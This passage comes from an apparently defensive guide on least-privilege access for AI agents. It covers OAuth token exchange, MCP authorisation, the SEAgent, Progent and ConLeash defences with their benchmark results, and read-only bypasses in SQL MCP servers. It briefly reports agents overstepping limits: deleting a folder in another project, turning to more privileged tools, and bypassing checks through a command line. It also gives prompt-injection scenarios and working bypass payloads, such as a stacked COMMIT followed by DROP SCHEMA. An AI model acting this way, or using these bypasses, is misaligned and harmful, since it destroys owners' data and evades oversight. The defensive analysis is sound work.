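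1. The user logs in, and the agent receives a token that represents her.
2. The agent sends this token to the authorisation server as the *subject token*, which identifies the person on whose behalf it is asking. It should also prove its own identity, because otherwise anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.
3. The agent can add an *actor token*, which identifies the party that will do the acting. This is optional, and so is the server's decision to name the actor in the new token.
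4. The agent states where it will use the new token and what for. The *audience* is the name of the target service, and the *scope* is a list of the kinds of access it wants there, such as reading records.
5. The server validates the tokens and applies its own policy. The subject token may contain a "may_act" field naming a party that may act for the user, which the server can compare with the agent that is asking.
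6. The server issues a new token with an expiry time. If it grants a different scope from the one requested, it must tell the agent. The token in the standard's own example lasts 60 seconds.
7. The agent sends the new token to the target service, which checks it before acting.

The exchange can narrow what a token allows, and Jones and colleagues suggest a restricted scope and a short lifetime to limit abuse. But they don't require the new token to allow less than the old one, so the owner has to set that rule on the authorisation server. A request that names several services can also grant more access than it appears to, because every requested scope applies at every named service. Three scopes at four services make twelve combinations, even if the agent needs only four.

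Each service also defines its own scopes, so a scope called "records:read" may cover one record or all 1,000. In the invented company, this scope limits the support worker's agent to her 40 records only if the database also checks which records the token's subject may read.

A token normally remains valid after it is exchanged for a new one. Revoking the original doesn't necessarily revoke the new token, because the standard creates no lasting link between them. A short lifetime therefore matters even when the new token's scope is narrow, since the agent's token may work until it expires, even if an owner has revoked the user's original.

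### Two agents in a chain

One agent often hands part of a task to another. Suppose Priya, a support worker, asks the support agent why a customer's export failed. The support agent passes the question to an analysis agent, which fetches the file from the export service. Each agent exchanges the token it received for a narrower one before making its own request. The token lifetimes below are invented.

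| Audience | Subject | Current actor | Scope | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Priya | None | Read tickets, reply to tickets, read exports | 30 minutes |
| Analysis agent | Priya | Support agent | Read tickets, read exports | 5 minutes |
| Export service | Priya | Analysis agent | Read exports | 1 minute |

The authorisation server should ensure that no exchange adds a permission the previous token lacked. If S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the scopes in the three rows, it should enforce S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂. Here the scope shrinks at each exchange. If an instruction in the export file hijacks the analysis agent, the agent can misuse Priya's access to tickets and exports for a few minutes, but it has no token for replying to customers.

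Suppose the support agent's developer skips the exchange and forwards Priya's original token. The analysis agent then has permission to reply to tickets for up to 30 minutes, and the hidden instruction could lead it to try to write to customers in Priya's name. Because the token doesn't identify an actor, the log would show only Priya.

The audience field limits the damage if services check it. The ticket system should reject this token because it is addressed to the support agent. But the analysis agent could present the token to the support agent, which would treat the request as Priya's and send the reply on the analysis agent's behalf. The analysis agent could also exchange the token for one addressed to the ticket system if the authorisation server doesn't check which agent is making the request.

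Even when both agents behave correctly, the standard gives the last service little control over the chain. The token for the export service can list the support agent as an earlier actor, but Jones and colleagues make such entries "informational only". The service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, so it cannot refuse a request on the grounds that the list includes an earlier agent it distrusts.

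Two proposals from 2026 are meant to improve these records. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard lacks common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors over successive exchanges, and proposes six formats for one. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses inconsistencies in how different kinds of token represent an actor. Both are drafts, so an owner cannot assume that products from different vendors will support them. Even a complete list of actors would not show the source of the text that prompted a request, and that information can get lost when agents pass tasks on.

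### What MCP requires

Many agents reach their tools through MCP, and its authorisation rules partly cover whose permissions an agent acts with. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application. It may include several clients and servers, sometimes in different organisations, and each connection raises the question of whose permissions apply.

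Authorisation is optional in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (*Authorization*, 2026). If a server reached over the web supports it, the client must name that server when requesting a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids the server from passing the client's token to another service. If the server needs to call another service, it uses a separate token from that service's authorisation server. Compliant software therefore cannot forward a token along the chain as Priya's support agent did.

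These rules don't specify whose permissions the separate token should carry. A server can follow them and still use one service account for every database request, which gives all its users the same access. An owner who wants intersection has to ask the server's developer how the server gets its tokens for other services and which user those tokens identify.

The harness can also start an MCP server on the same machine and exchange messages with it without a web connection. The specification advises these local servers to take their credentials from the environment instead of following the rules for web connections. A local server may therefore act with any credentials the owner left there, regardless of who made the request.

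The rules for choosing scopes can also let a token gain permissions over time. A web server can specify which scopes a request needs. If it doesn't, the client should request every scope on the server's published list, which the server's developers are meant to keep to a basic minimum. When a later request needs more, the client should ask for the new scopes together with those it requested before. If an agent reads files in the morning and needs to write one in the afternoon, its new token covers both reading and writing, and the procedure has no step that removes the write permission after the file is saved. Requesting the old and new scopes together avoids repeated interruptions, but over a long session the token can collect the permissions of every task the agent has done. Authorising each task separately, without the old scopes, would prevent that but would require more prompts.

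### When intersection blocks useful work

A fair objection to intersection is that it blocks automation nobody considers improper. In the invented company, the nightly job has no user, so it can do nothing. A support worker who may read 40 records cannot get the average response time across all 1,000, even if the company is happy for her to know it. Organisations often give software more permissions than its users have so that it can do such work. Tymshare's compiler, for example, had to write to a statistics file that ordinary users were not supposed to change.

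One option is to create a *task-specific service identity*, an account used for a single job. If the nightly job sends renewal reminders to 120 customers, its account can read those 120 records instead of all 1,000, and its actions will be logged under the job's name. To provide the average response time, the company can write a function that runs under a separate account and returns only that figure. The support worker can call the function without gaining access to the underlying records.

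These accounts bring back some of the old problems. Each is another standing permission that someone must track and eventually remove. A function can also become a confused deputy if its caller controls the inputs. The support worker could learn one customer's figure by asking for the average over a group containing only that customer. The function therefore needs to reject very small groups, just as Instagram's recovery tool needed to verify the email address.

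Another option is a *short-lived grant*, in which a person approves an extra permission for one task and the permission expires soon afterwards. This suits rare exceptions that arise while someone is available to judge them. It works badly for frequent requests, because a person who sees the same prompt twenty times a day may stop reading it. It also doesn't work at night unless someone approves the task in advance.

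For work that must continue while a user is away, Jones and colleagues allow the authorisation server to issue a *refresh token*, which an agent can use to get new access tokens after the original credential has expired. Each access token may last only a minute, but the agent can keep replacing them for as long as the refresh token works. The owner should therefore record the refresh token in the inventory as a standing permission, with the name of the user whose access it extends and a date on which it must end.

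## Limiting each tool to what the task requires

A token can identify the right user and still allow far more than her request needs. Priya's token lets the support agent read every export she is entitled to read, although today's ticket concerns one file. To limit access to what the ticket requires, the owner needs rules about the task and a mechanism that applies them to every call the agent makes.

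### Five places to set a limit

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels. The table gives one example rule for each level, written for the invented support agent as it investigates a failed export.

| Level | What the rule limits | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model is shown | Offer the ticket reader, export lookup, script runner and reply tool, but not the refund tool |
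| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | Allow the script runner only after the agent has fetched an export file |
| Argument | The object, recipient, path or amount | Look up exports only for the customer who wrote the ticket |
| Data | How much comes back to the model | Return each export's date, size and error code, without payment details |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | Let the analysis agent read this one file and nothing else |

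An owner who applies only the first row hides some tools but leaves the others unrestricted. The export lookup, for instance, still returns any customer's exports until the argument rule restricts it. Owners should usually write that rule first, because it determines which object the agent acts on. Invocation rules are harder to write because the owner has to know in what order a sensible agent would work.

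Rules that limit each tool call separately can miss what several calls reveal together. A personal assistant may be allowed to read a calendar, a location history, an inbox and a contact list, and could combine them to infer a relationship that none of them discloses alone. Surapani and colleagues compare this with an old database problem, in which several individually harmless statistical queries together reveal protected information. They found no settled remedy. Capping how many records the agent may read in one task is a crude but easy first step.

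### Four kinds of check

A *per-call check* is a rule, program or person that allows or refuses each tool call when the agent makes it. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every call against a declared policy before it runs, with the identities of the agent and the original user attached. The owner can use one of four kinds of check, or combine them.

| Check | Information available to it | Main cost |
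|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The tool's name and arguments | Someone must write and maintain rules for every tool |
| Attribute-based policy | Also facts about the user, agent, object, purpose and time | The facts must be correct and come from a trustworthy source |
| Reviewing model | The call, plus whatever conversation the harness supplies | Delay, fees, and answers that can vary or be manipulated |
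| Person | What the prompt displays, plus knowledge of what she wanted | Interruptions, fading attention, and nobody there at night |

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time and runs almost instantly, but it can be written incorrectly. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* points out that an error in a policy can break a working feature or create a security hole.

Attribute-based policies can express more detailed rules, such as "send a file outside the company only if its label is public". But Surapani and colleagues warn that some attributes may come from the model that the policy is supposed to govern. If the agent states the purpose of each call, an injected instruction can make it state a false one.

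A reviewing model can judge a call that nobody foresaw, but it is also a language model reading untrusted text. Ji and colleagues cite attacks in which the injected instruction compromises the defending model as well, so a reviewing model works better as an extra filter than as the last defense. Surapani and colleagues would keep firm rules for anything non-negotiable, such as sending personal data to an outside domain, and use a risk score only to decide whether an otherwise permitted call needs approval or extra logging.

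The owner also has to decide where to put the check. A check next to the model has the most information about the task, but the agent may be able to bypass it. The agent can't bypass a check at the service that holds the data, but that check may receive only a valid credential, with no information about why the request was made. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request from a command line, so a check on the hosting company's MCP tools would not have run. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend layered checks, with one near the model to drop irrelevant tools, one around each tool to check its arguments, and one at the service to check the final operation.

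### SEAgent: checking the path behind a call

Most checks examine one call at a time. SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built to approximate their ideal set of necessary actions, also examines how information reached the call. Before the agent starts, someone labels its components:

| Label | What carries it | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Tools | Local, external, physical |
| Action | Tools | Read, write, execute |
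| Sensitivity | Tools | Low, moderate, high |
| Privacy | Tool results, reference databases | General, personal |
| Integrity | Tool results, reference databases, agents | Trusted, unfiltered |

"Unfiltered" means that nobody has verified the source, so it may contain planted instructions. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a directed graph whose nodes are the user, agents, tools and databases, and each edge records a call, a message or a returned result. When an agent attempts a new call, SEAgent looks for paths in the graph that match its policies.

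Each policy consists of an action (allow, deny or ask the user), a path pattern and a condition on the labels. The researchers used four, all of which deny:

1. Results from an external, unfiltered tool lead to a tool that writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity.
2. Results from a tool that returns personal data and has high sensitivity lead to the email tool.
3. Text from an unfiltered database leads to any tool above low sensitivity.
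4. A message from an unfiltered agent leads to any tool above low sensitivity, directly or through other agents.

The fourth policy covers the smart-lock demonstration, where the path runs from the untrusted search agent to the lock agent to the unlocking tool. SEAgent blocks the last step, even though the lock agent is trusted and can normally use that tool.

SEAgent checks the most specific policies first and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the call, so it doesn't block harmful paths that nobody anticipated. A user who answers an "ask" prompt with "always allow this pattern" creates a permanent exception, which takes priority.

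SEAgent clears both its graph and the conversation between requests. If it kept the graph, an earlier web search would make a later, unrelated request look suspicious. If it cleared only the graph, an instruction planted earlier in the conversation could affect a later request with no path in the graph leading back to it. SEAgent stores past requests and results with their sources, and for each new request, a second model selects the stored entries that seem relevant. The model returns only their index numbers, and SEAgent restores those entries together with their edges in the graph.

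### What SEAgent's tests measured

The researchers compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence. IsolateGPT's planning model, called the hub, assigns subtasks to isolated "spokes", each with its own model and tool. IsolateGPT treats a call outside the plan as a possible attack. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
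|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: planted text triggers a harmful tool | 7.2–21.8% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: planted text causes data theft | 43.3–46.1% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, extended: planted text in a reference database | 49.7–80.0% | 43.0–54.6% at the hub, 3.3–5.9% at a spoke | 0% |
| AgentDojo: planted text in banking, Slack, travel and office tasks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

The two defences perform almost equally against text planted in tool results. IsolateGPT fails mainly when poisoned text reaches the hub, because the attacker's instruction then becomes part of the plan.

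The researchers used API-Bank, a set of benign tasks, to test whether the defences interfered with ordinary work. They measured how many tool calls and arguments were correct, and how many harmless tasks each defence flagged as attacks.

| Tools needed | Correct: unprotected | Correct: IsolateGPT | Correct: SEAgent | Wrongly flagged: IsolateGPT | Wrongly flagged: SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
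| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% | 5.9% | 5.1% |

SEAgent's memory component was off in that comparison. In a different version of the test with memory on, the share of correct calls on two-tool tasks was 50.0%, against 74.4% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues rightly describe the average difference, 68.3% against 73.0%, as modest, but the two-tool figures are more relevant to an owner whose tasks mostly need two tools. SEAgent also did well on two multi-agent scenarios, a travel planner and a mortgage adviser. Those runs had no labels and enforced no policies, so they don't show how much useful work the policies would block.

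Both false alarms on API-Bank occurred because the agent read Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered", before trying to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers would relabel Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these alarms but also remove the protection against text planted on a site that anyone can edit.

The first policy would block every reply from the support agent, because its ticket reader returns a stranger's text and replying to a customer counts as executing an action of moderate sensitivity. The owner could change "deny" to "ask", or exempt the reply tool and rely on other checks there. API-Bank may contain few tasks of this kind. AgentDojo is more likely to contain them, but its results cover only attack success.

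Several attacks fall outside the benchmarks:

- **Malicious users.** SEAgent keeps each user's history and graph separate, and the researchers argue from that design without testing it.
- **Untrusted agents and confused deputies.** The evidence is the smart-lock case study, since no large benchmark existed.
- **Malicious tools.** The researchers assume that tools come from a trusted supplier. This excludes tool poisoning, which Microsoft describes as a malicious server hiding instructions in its tool descriptions. The model reads those descriptions before making any call, so they would add no edge to the graph.
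- **Agents that overstep unprompted.** The researchers assume that this doesn't happen.

The policies also depend on accurate labels, and the 0% result holds for tools whose labels a person had corrected. When OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators independently labelled 80 tools, their overall agreement was high (Cohen's κ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Agreement was lower, at 0.77, for sensitivity, which three of the four policies use to judge the tool at the end of the path. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while the humans rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. With the model's label, none of the four policies would stop an attacker from using that tool.

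### Writing the policy from the request

SEAgent applies the same four policies to every task. Other systems use a narrower policy for each task, and they differ in where that policy comes from.

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), people specify what each task may do in a reviewed file that lists the permitted pairs of action and resource. The model cannot write or extend the list, and the service checks each pair before acting. This avoids guessing what the user meant and suits a job that repeats every night. At a support desk where no two tickets are alike, someone would constantly have to write new lists.

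Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) write in *AgenTRIM* that an agent may keep permissions it doesn't need or, conversely, fail to call a tool it does need. According to Surapani and colleagues, AgenTRIM first reconstructs and verifies each tool's interface offline, then filters the available tools at every step. The offline check should therefore reveal, before the agent runs, any tool whose description understates what it can do.

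Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, derive the policy from the user's request. A language model writes rules about tool names and arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against them. Unlike SEAgent, Progent blocks a call that matches no rule. In their main example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week" says:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
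2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes adding tools to read emails, look up the Slack account and post a message. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model narrows the posting rule to that recipient, and the change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email. If the planted text persuades the model to propose such a rule, that is another widening and needs approval.

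Progent doesn't leave it to the model to decide what counts as widening. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, compares the two policies. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals.

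The solver check answers a criticism in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) that hostile tool results could lead Progent's updates to relax its limits. The paper's other criticism, that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, still applies to Progent's optional organisation-wide rules, which take priority over the rules for each task.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents remained useful on both. The researchers simulated a careless user who approved every update that widened permissions, so the solver's verdicts blocked nothing and the reduction came from the policies the model wrote. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests that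 a more careful user would not face many prompts. Progent's 1.0% and SEAgent's 0% are too close to rank the two systems, since they were tested in different set-ups.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which also starts from the request but aims to replace OAuth's permissions, which cover whole kinds of operation. PAuth derives permissions from "slices" of the task as the user worded it, and treats the agent as untrusted. The paper compares the agent to an escrow company, which handles a transaction without being trusted with general control of the parties' money.

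### When the policy is wider than the request

All three automatic systems can enforce a policy exactly as written and still allow too much. This risk is greatest for PAuth and Progent, because they start from ordinary language.

Take another invented case. Priya tells the support agent to "close the old export tickets from Acme". Acme has 60 open tickets about exports, and she means the 12 that nobody has touched for a year. The model writes a rule that allows the agent to close any Acme ticket about exports. If W is the set of calls she wanted and P₁ is the first policy, the excess is

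A(P₁) \ W = 60 − 12 = 48 tickets

The check would stop the agent from closing another customer's ticket, but it would allow all 48 of these. Progent's solver wouldn't flag the excess permission, because it compares each policy with the one before it and the excess was there from the start. An attack benchmark wouldn't count the error either, because there was no attack.

*Beyond OAuth* anticipates the objection that a precise permission cannot come from an imprecise description. It replies that PAuth addresses an authorisation problem by replacing permission for operations with permission for tasks. That scope is reasonable, but the owner still has to work out what an imprecise description means. Surapani and colleagues add that a manipulated prompt may ask for a broader slice than the user intended. Progent assumes that the user's own request is harmless, and a user who pastes a stranger's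 email into her request breaks that assumption without noticing.

Automatic narrowing has a related weakness. In the earlier homeowner example, an attacker had tampered with the message containing the daughter's ID. If the first policy lets the agent grant front-door access to any ID because the right one isn't known yet, the model might narrow the rule to the attacker's ID after reading the message. That change would take effect without approval because it is a narrowing, and the policy would then block the daughter and admit the attacker. It is safer to withhold the grant tool until the agent has the ID, so that adding the tool counts as a widening and the homeowner sees the name.

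For Priya's tickets, the harness could run the rule as a search before the agent closes anything and show her the result. She would notice that the search returned 60 tickets when she expected 12. A preview like this interrupts the user once per task, and it works only when the affected objects can be listed in advance.

Researchers have begun to measure directly how permissive policies are. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) mentions AuthBench, which has models produce a least-privilege set of permissions, and Ajar, which measures how much privilege a defence leaves open. An owner comparing products would learn more from a measure like Ajar's than from another attack success rate near zero.

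### Approval prompts and what they offer

When a request is ambiguous, the user knows what she meant, but the usual permission prompt is a poor way to find out. It names a tool and offers only "allow once" or "always allow", and many people answer out of habit. Before the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), only 3 of the 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to dismiss them.

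A user who clicks "always allow" for a file-search tool because the agent needs a price list has also allowed the agent to search her home directory. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a permission prompt show the operation, its target and arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The prompt should also let the user narrow or edit the call, and should appear only when the decision matters.

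Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program between the harness and its MCP servers, to let users grant narrower permissions. For example, when the agent wants to search for pricing data, the user can allow searches in the current file only or in the sales folder. Later searches within the chosen scope run without a prompt, but a search outside it prompts the user again.

To decide whether an earlier approval covers a new call, ConLeash describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from (l_i), where it goes (l_o), whether it is sensitive (τ), and what the call does (E), such as reading or deleting. A call φ falls within an approval φ′ if

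l_i ⊑ l_i′, l_o ⊑ l_o′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊆ E′

where ⊑ means "is no broader than". All four conditions must hold. Permission to read a folder doesn't cover deleting from it, because the effect is different, and it doesn't cover emailing its contents, because the destination is different. The user can also state fixed prohibitions, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. These override any approval. ConLeash tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so compressing a file before emailing it doesn't evade the rule.

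In the study, participants gave a lasting approval in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, against 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. The higher rate is meant to be an improvement, since each approval had a limited scope and ConLeash could let 41.9% of tool calls through without asking. The rate doesn't show how narrow the chosen scopes were, and a user in a hurry can pick the broadest option as easily as "always allow". Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. This evidence is encouraging but early, since the study had only 16 participants, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn.

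The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. They counted 291 of the 1,435 tool calls as going beyond what the user had approved earlier.

| Check | Calls beyond the approved scope that it caught |
|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a tool or server | 0 of 291 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 6 of 291 |
| ConLeash | 278 of 291 |

Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, uses a model to judge whether each call is risky. In one session, the agent had been working in one project and then deleted a folder in another. Auto mode approved this as a local file operation, while ConLeash flagged it. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. They acknowledge that Auto mode has a different job, which is to look for operations that are dangerous in themselves. The second row still matters to an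 owner who expects a reviewing model to track what the user agreed to.

ConLeash also relies on a language model, which translates each call into the four properties before fixed rules make the decision. A wrong translation leads to a wrong decision. Translation took 4.69 seconds per call, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for applying the rules, although caching could remove much of the delay. On the researchers' own benchmark of 984 largely synthetic sessions, ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. But errors add up over a session, and it got every step right in 82.6% of sessions that involved several MCP servers.

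ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote, but the other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to parse. It also cannot express a time limit like "allow for today", so an approval meant for one afternoon can remain in force after that unless the owner removes it some other way.

### When nobody can answer

When no one is available overnight, an approval prompt either stops the agent's job or delays it until someone arrives. Owners are tempted to avoid both by approving everything in advance, which restores the standing permission they were trying to remove.

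It is better for the owner to set Progent to refuse every widening automatically, or to approve widenings only for named tools, such as those that read trusted local data. Refusing every widening is safe, but in the example of Alice's email, the agent would find the to-do list and then be unable to do any of it. The owner of a nightly job should therefore run it a few times during the day, note which calls it needs, and write them into a fixed list that someone reviews. Requests outside the list can wait until morning.

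The owner must also choose what happens after a refusal. Progent can end the run, notify the user, or return an error to the agent. By default it returns an error, with a message suggesting that the agent try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent that has picked the wrong tool, and in Progent's tests it let agents finish the legitimate task after a blocked attack. But Yang and colleagues found that agents often turned to more privileged tools when ordinary ones failed, and a refusal may also push them toward those tools. An agent with a command line may bypass the check on its next attempt. For unattended work that can change or delete data, ending the run after the first or second refusal is the better default. The owner should also refuse calls that schedule further work unless someone has reviewed them, because a check on the scheduling call doesn't cover what the job does later.

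## Giving an agent database access without letting it write

Rules that restrict a tool's arguments work well when the argument is a recipient or a file path. They are harder to apply to a database tool, which often takes a whole SQL query as its only argument, because one query can read, change or delete anything the database login permits. Owners who want an agent to query their data without altering it therefore tend to rely on a "read-only mode" in the MCP server that forwards the queries. Since 2025, researchers have found ways around many of these modes, mostly with ordinary SQL.

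### The flaw in the reference Postgres server

Anthropic, the company that introduced MCP, published reference servers for developers to use or copy. One offered agents read-only access to PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how a user could get around the restriction and delete every table.

The server relied on a *transaction*, a group of statements that a database handles as one unit. COMMIT ends a transaction and keeps its changes, while ROLLBACK ends it and discards them. If a program opens a transaction as read-only, PostgreSQL rejects any attempt inside it to change a table. For every query from the agent, the server did the following:

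1. It took a connection from a *pool*, a set of open database connections that successive requests share.
2. It opened a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the agent's query exactly as written.
4. It rolled the transaction back and returned the connection to the pool.

This was enough to block a single statement that tried to delete the tables. But the server's driver, the library that carries SQL to the database, accepted *stacked statements*, which are several statements in one string, separated by semicolons. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user mentions a database migration and asks the agent to run a query "as is". PostgreSQL then receives these lines:

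```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;           -- from the server
COMMIT; DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE;    -- from the agent
ROLLBACK;                              -- from the server
```

The COMMIT ends the read-only transaction. The DROP statement, which deletes the schema named "public" and every table in it, then runs outside the transaction, where PostgreSQL allows writes. The server's ROLLBACK comes too late to undo anything and produces only a warning.

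Datadog patched the server to send each query as a *prepared statement*, which PostgreSQL parses before running and which can contain only one SQL statement. A string containing two now causes an error before either runs. The agent can still send COMMIT by itself, but nothing can follow it in the same call, and the next call opens a new read-only transaction. The patch also closes the connection after every call, so no session state carries over to the next. Parameterised queries, the usual fix for SQL injection, don't fit here because this server existed to run queries that no programmer had written in advance.

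The first release, on 19 November 2024, contained the flaw. A researcher reported it eight days later through HackerOne, a service for disclosing vulnerabilities. Datadog, unaware of that report, sent its own with a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, received the patch on 9 April and released a fixed package the same day. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the project.

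However, the packages that people install stayed unpatched. When Datadog published its findings on 21 August, developers were still downloading the flawed version about 21,000 times a week from npm, a public library of software packages. An owner who finds a fix in the source code should also check which version is running.

### Checks on the wording of a query

Many other servers check a query's text to decide whether it is harmless. The simplest check looks at the first word. ExecuteAutomation's server accepted any query that began with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data. OSV's vulnerability record *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), also catalogued as CVE-2025-59333, reports that the server's PostgreSQL driver accepted several statements in one query, so a write could follow the SELECT. Node.js Security's *SQL Injection and Bypassing "Read-Only" Mode in Xata's MCP Server* describes a similar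 bypass in Xata's server.

Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool and found two more weak checks. A server for the Apache Pinot database checked only that a query began with SELECT. One for Apache Doris checked only the first part of the query, and it also added a caller-supplied database name to the query without checking it. The Doris server had user authentication and clearance levels, but neither helped once the unchecked text reached the database.

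ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases, combined a first-word check with a list of forbidden words. In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki describes getting past both by following a harmless SELECT with a statement that renamed a table. The list had no entry for renaming, and ProxySQL had opened its MySQL connection in a mode that permits several statements in one query. The tool returned only the SELECT's result, so its reply looked like a successful read. Sawicki discovered the change by looking at the database itself. Version 4.0.9 fixes the flaw, and he recommends turning that mode off for read-only connections as well as parsing each query properly.

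Lists of forbidden words also fail when the database has another way to express the same command. An AWS server for PostgreSQL blocked the keyword SET, which changes a session's settings. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* explains that the filter matched SET only as a whole word, so it missed set_config, a function that does the same thing. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) warns that an attacker could exploit the incomplete list by placing SQL in material that a legitimate user's agent processes. AWS released the fix on 25 June but did not announce the vulnerability until 4 September, so anyone who waited for the announcement to upgrade ran the flawed version for another ten weeks.

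AWS's MySQL server had a related problem with comments. MySQL treats a comment between two words as a space, but the server's pattern did not. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), this let a query reach commands that read and write files. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) says that the effective boundary is the permissions of the configured MySQL user and calls the server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard", which is a fair description of every check in this group.

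### When a SELECT does more than read

Even a correct test for SELECT is not enough, because a SELECT can call functions that have side effects. In ExecuteAutomation's case, one query could list the sessions running on the database and another could end one of them. A company may also have its own functions that update records, which an agent can call from a SELECT.

Postgres MCP Pro's restricted mode checked the function names in each query. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that the check skipped functions in the FROM clause, the part of a query that usually names a table. An attacker could call a function there to read files on the database machine.

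Langroid, a framework for building agents, searched each query's text for dangerous function names, then used a parser to confirm that the query was a SELECT. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54760* found that a function name passed the text search if it was in quotation marks or followed by a comment. The parser then accepted the query because it was a SELECT. According to OffSeq, this restored access to a file-reading function that an earlier security fix was supposed to block.

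Some statements can act outside the database. PostgreSQL's COPY ... TO PROGRAM command, for example, sends data to a program on the machine that hosts the database. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reports that AWS's PostgreSQL server allowed this command in its default read-only mode, which could let an attacker run operating-system commands on that machine. A read-only transaction would not have prevented this, since the command changes no table. Even on the unpatched server, the flaw affected only databases that customers hosted themselves, and only if the agent's account was a superuser or had a specific right to run programs.

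These failures all occur because the check and the database interpret queries by different rules, so an attacker looks for text that they interpret differently. A better parser reduces these differences, but each new database feature can introduce more.

It is unclear how many servers have such gaps. Vivek (2026) writes in *MCP Servers for SQL* that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found read-only bypasses in 14 servers in July 2026, including MariaDB's official one. This account is second-hand, and Vivek misdates Datadog's article by eight months, so the figure needs confirmation. But the individual vulnerability records are enough to show that an owner shouldn't treat a read-only switch as a boundary.

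### An account that can only read

Permissions on the database account, which PostgreSQL calls a *role*, are the more dependable limit. PostgreSQL checks them after it has parsed the query and identified which operation it will perform on which table, so comments, unusual spellings and stacked statements can't bypass them. If the reference server had logged in with a read-only role, the COMMIT in Datadog's example would still have ended the transaction, but PostgreSQL would have rejected the DROP.

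AWS recommends granting a read-only agent three permissions: CONNECT, to open the database; USAGE, to refer to objects in a schema; and SELECT, to read tables. For the invented support agent, an administrator could set this up as follows:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE support TO support_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA helpdesk TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON helpdesk.tickets, helpdesk.exports TO support_agent;
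ALTER ROLE support_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

The last line follows AWS's advice to make transactions read-only for the whole role, but a session can override this default, so withholding write permissions matters more. The role should also own no tables, because an owner can change or delete them, and it should never be an administrator's account.

A role with read-only access to tables may still be able to change data by calling a function. In PostgreSQL, a function's author can set it to run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's, and by default any role can call a new function. If an administrator owns a function that is set up this way and closes accounts, the agent may be able to close accounts by calling it. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The administrator should look for such functions and revoke the right to call them from every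 role that doesn't need it.

An owner can also point the agent at a *read replica*, a copy that the database keeps up to date from the original. PostgreSQL rejects changes to tables on such a copy, even from an administrator. But the agent can still read everything its role permits, and a role with enough privileges can run programs on the machine that hosts the copy.

### Settings left on a pooled connection

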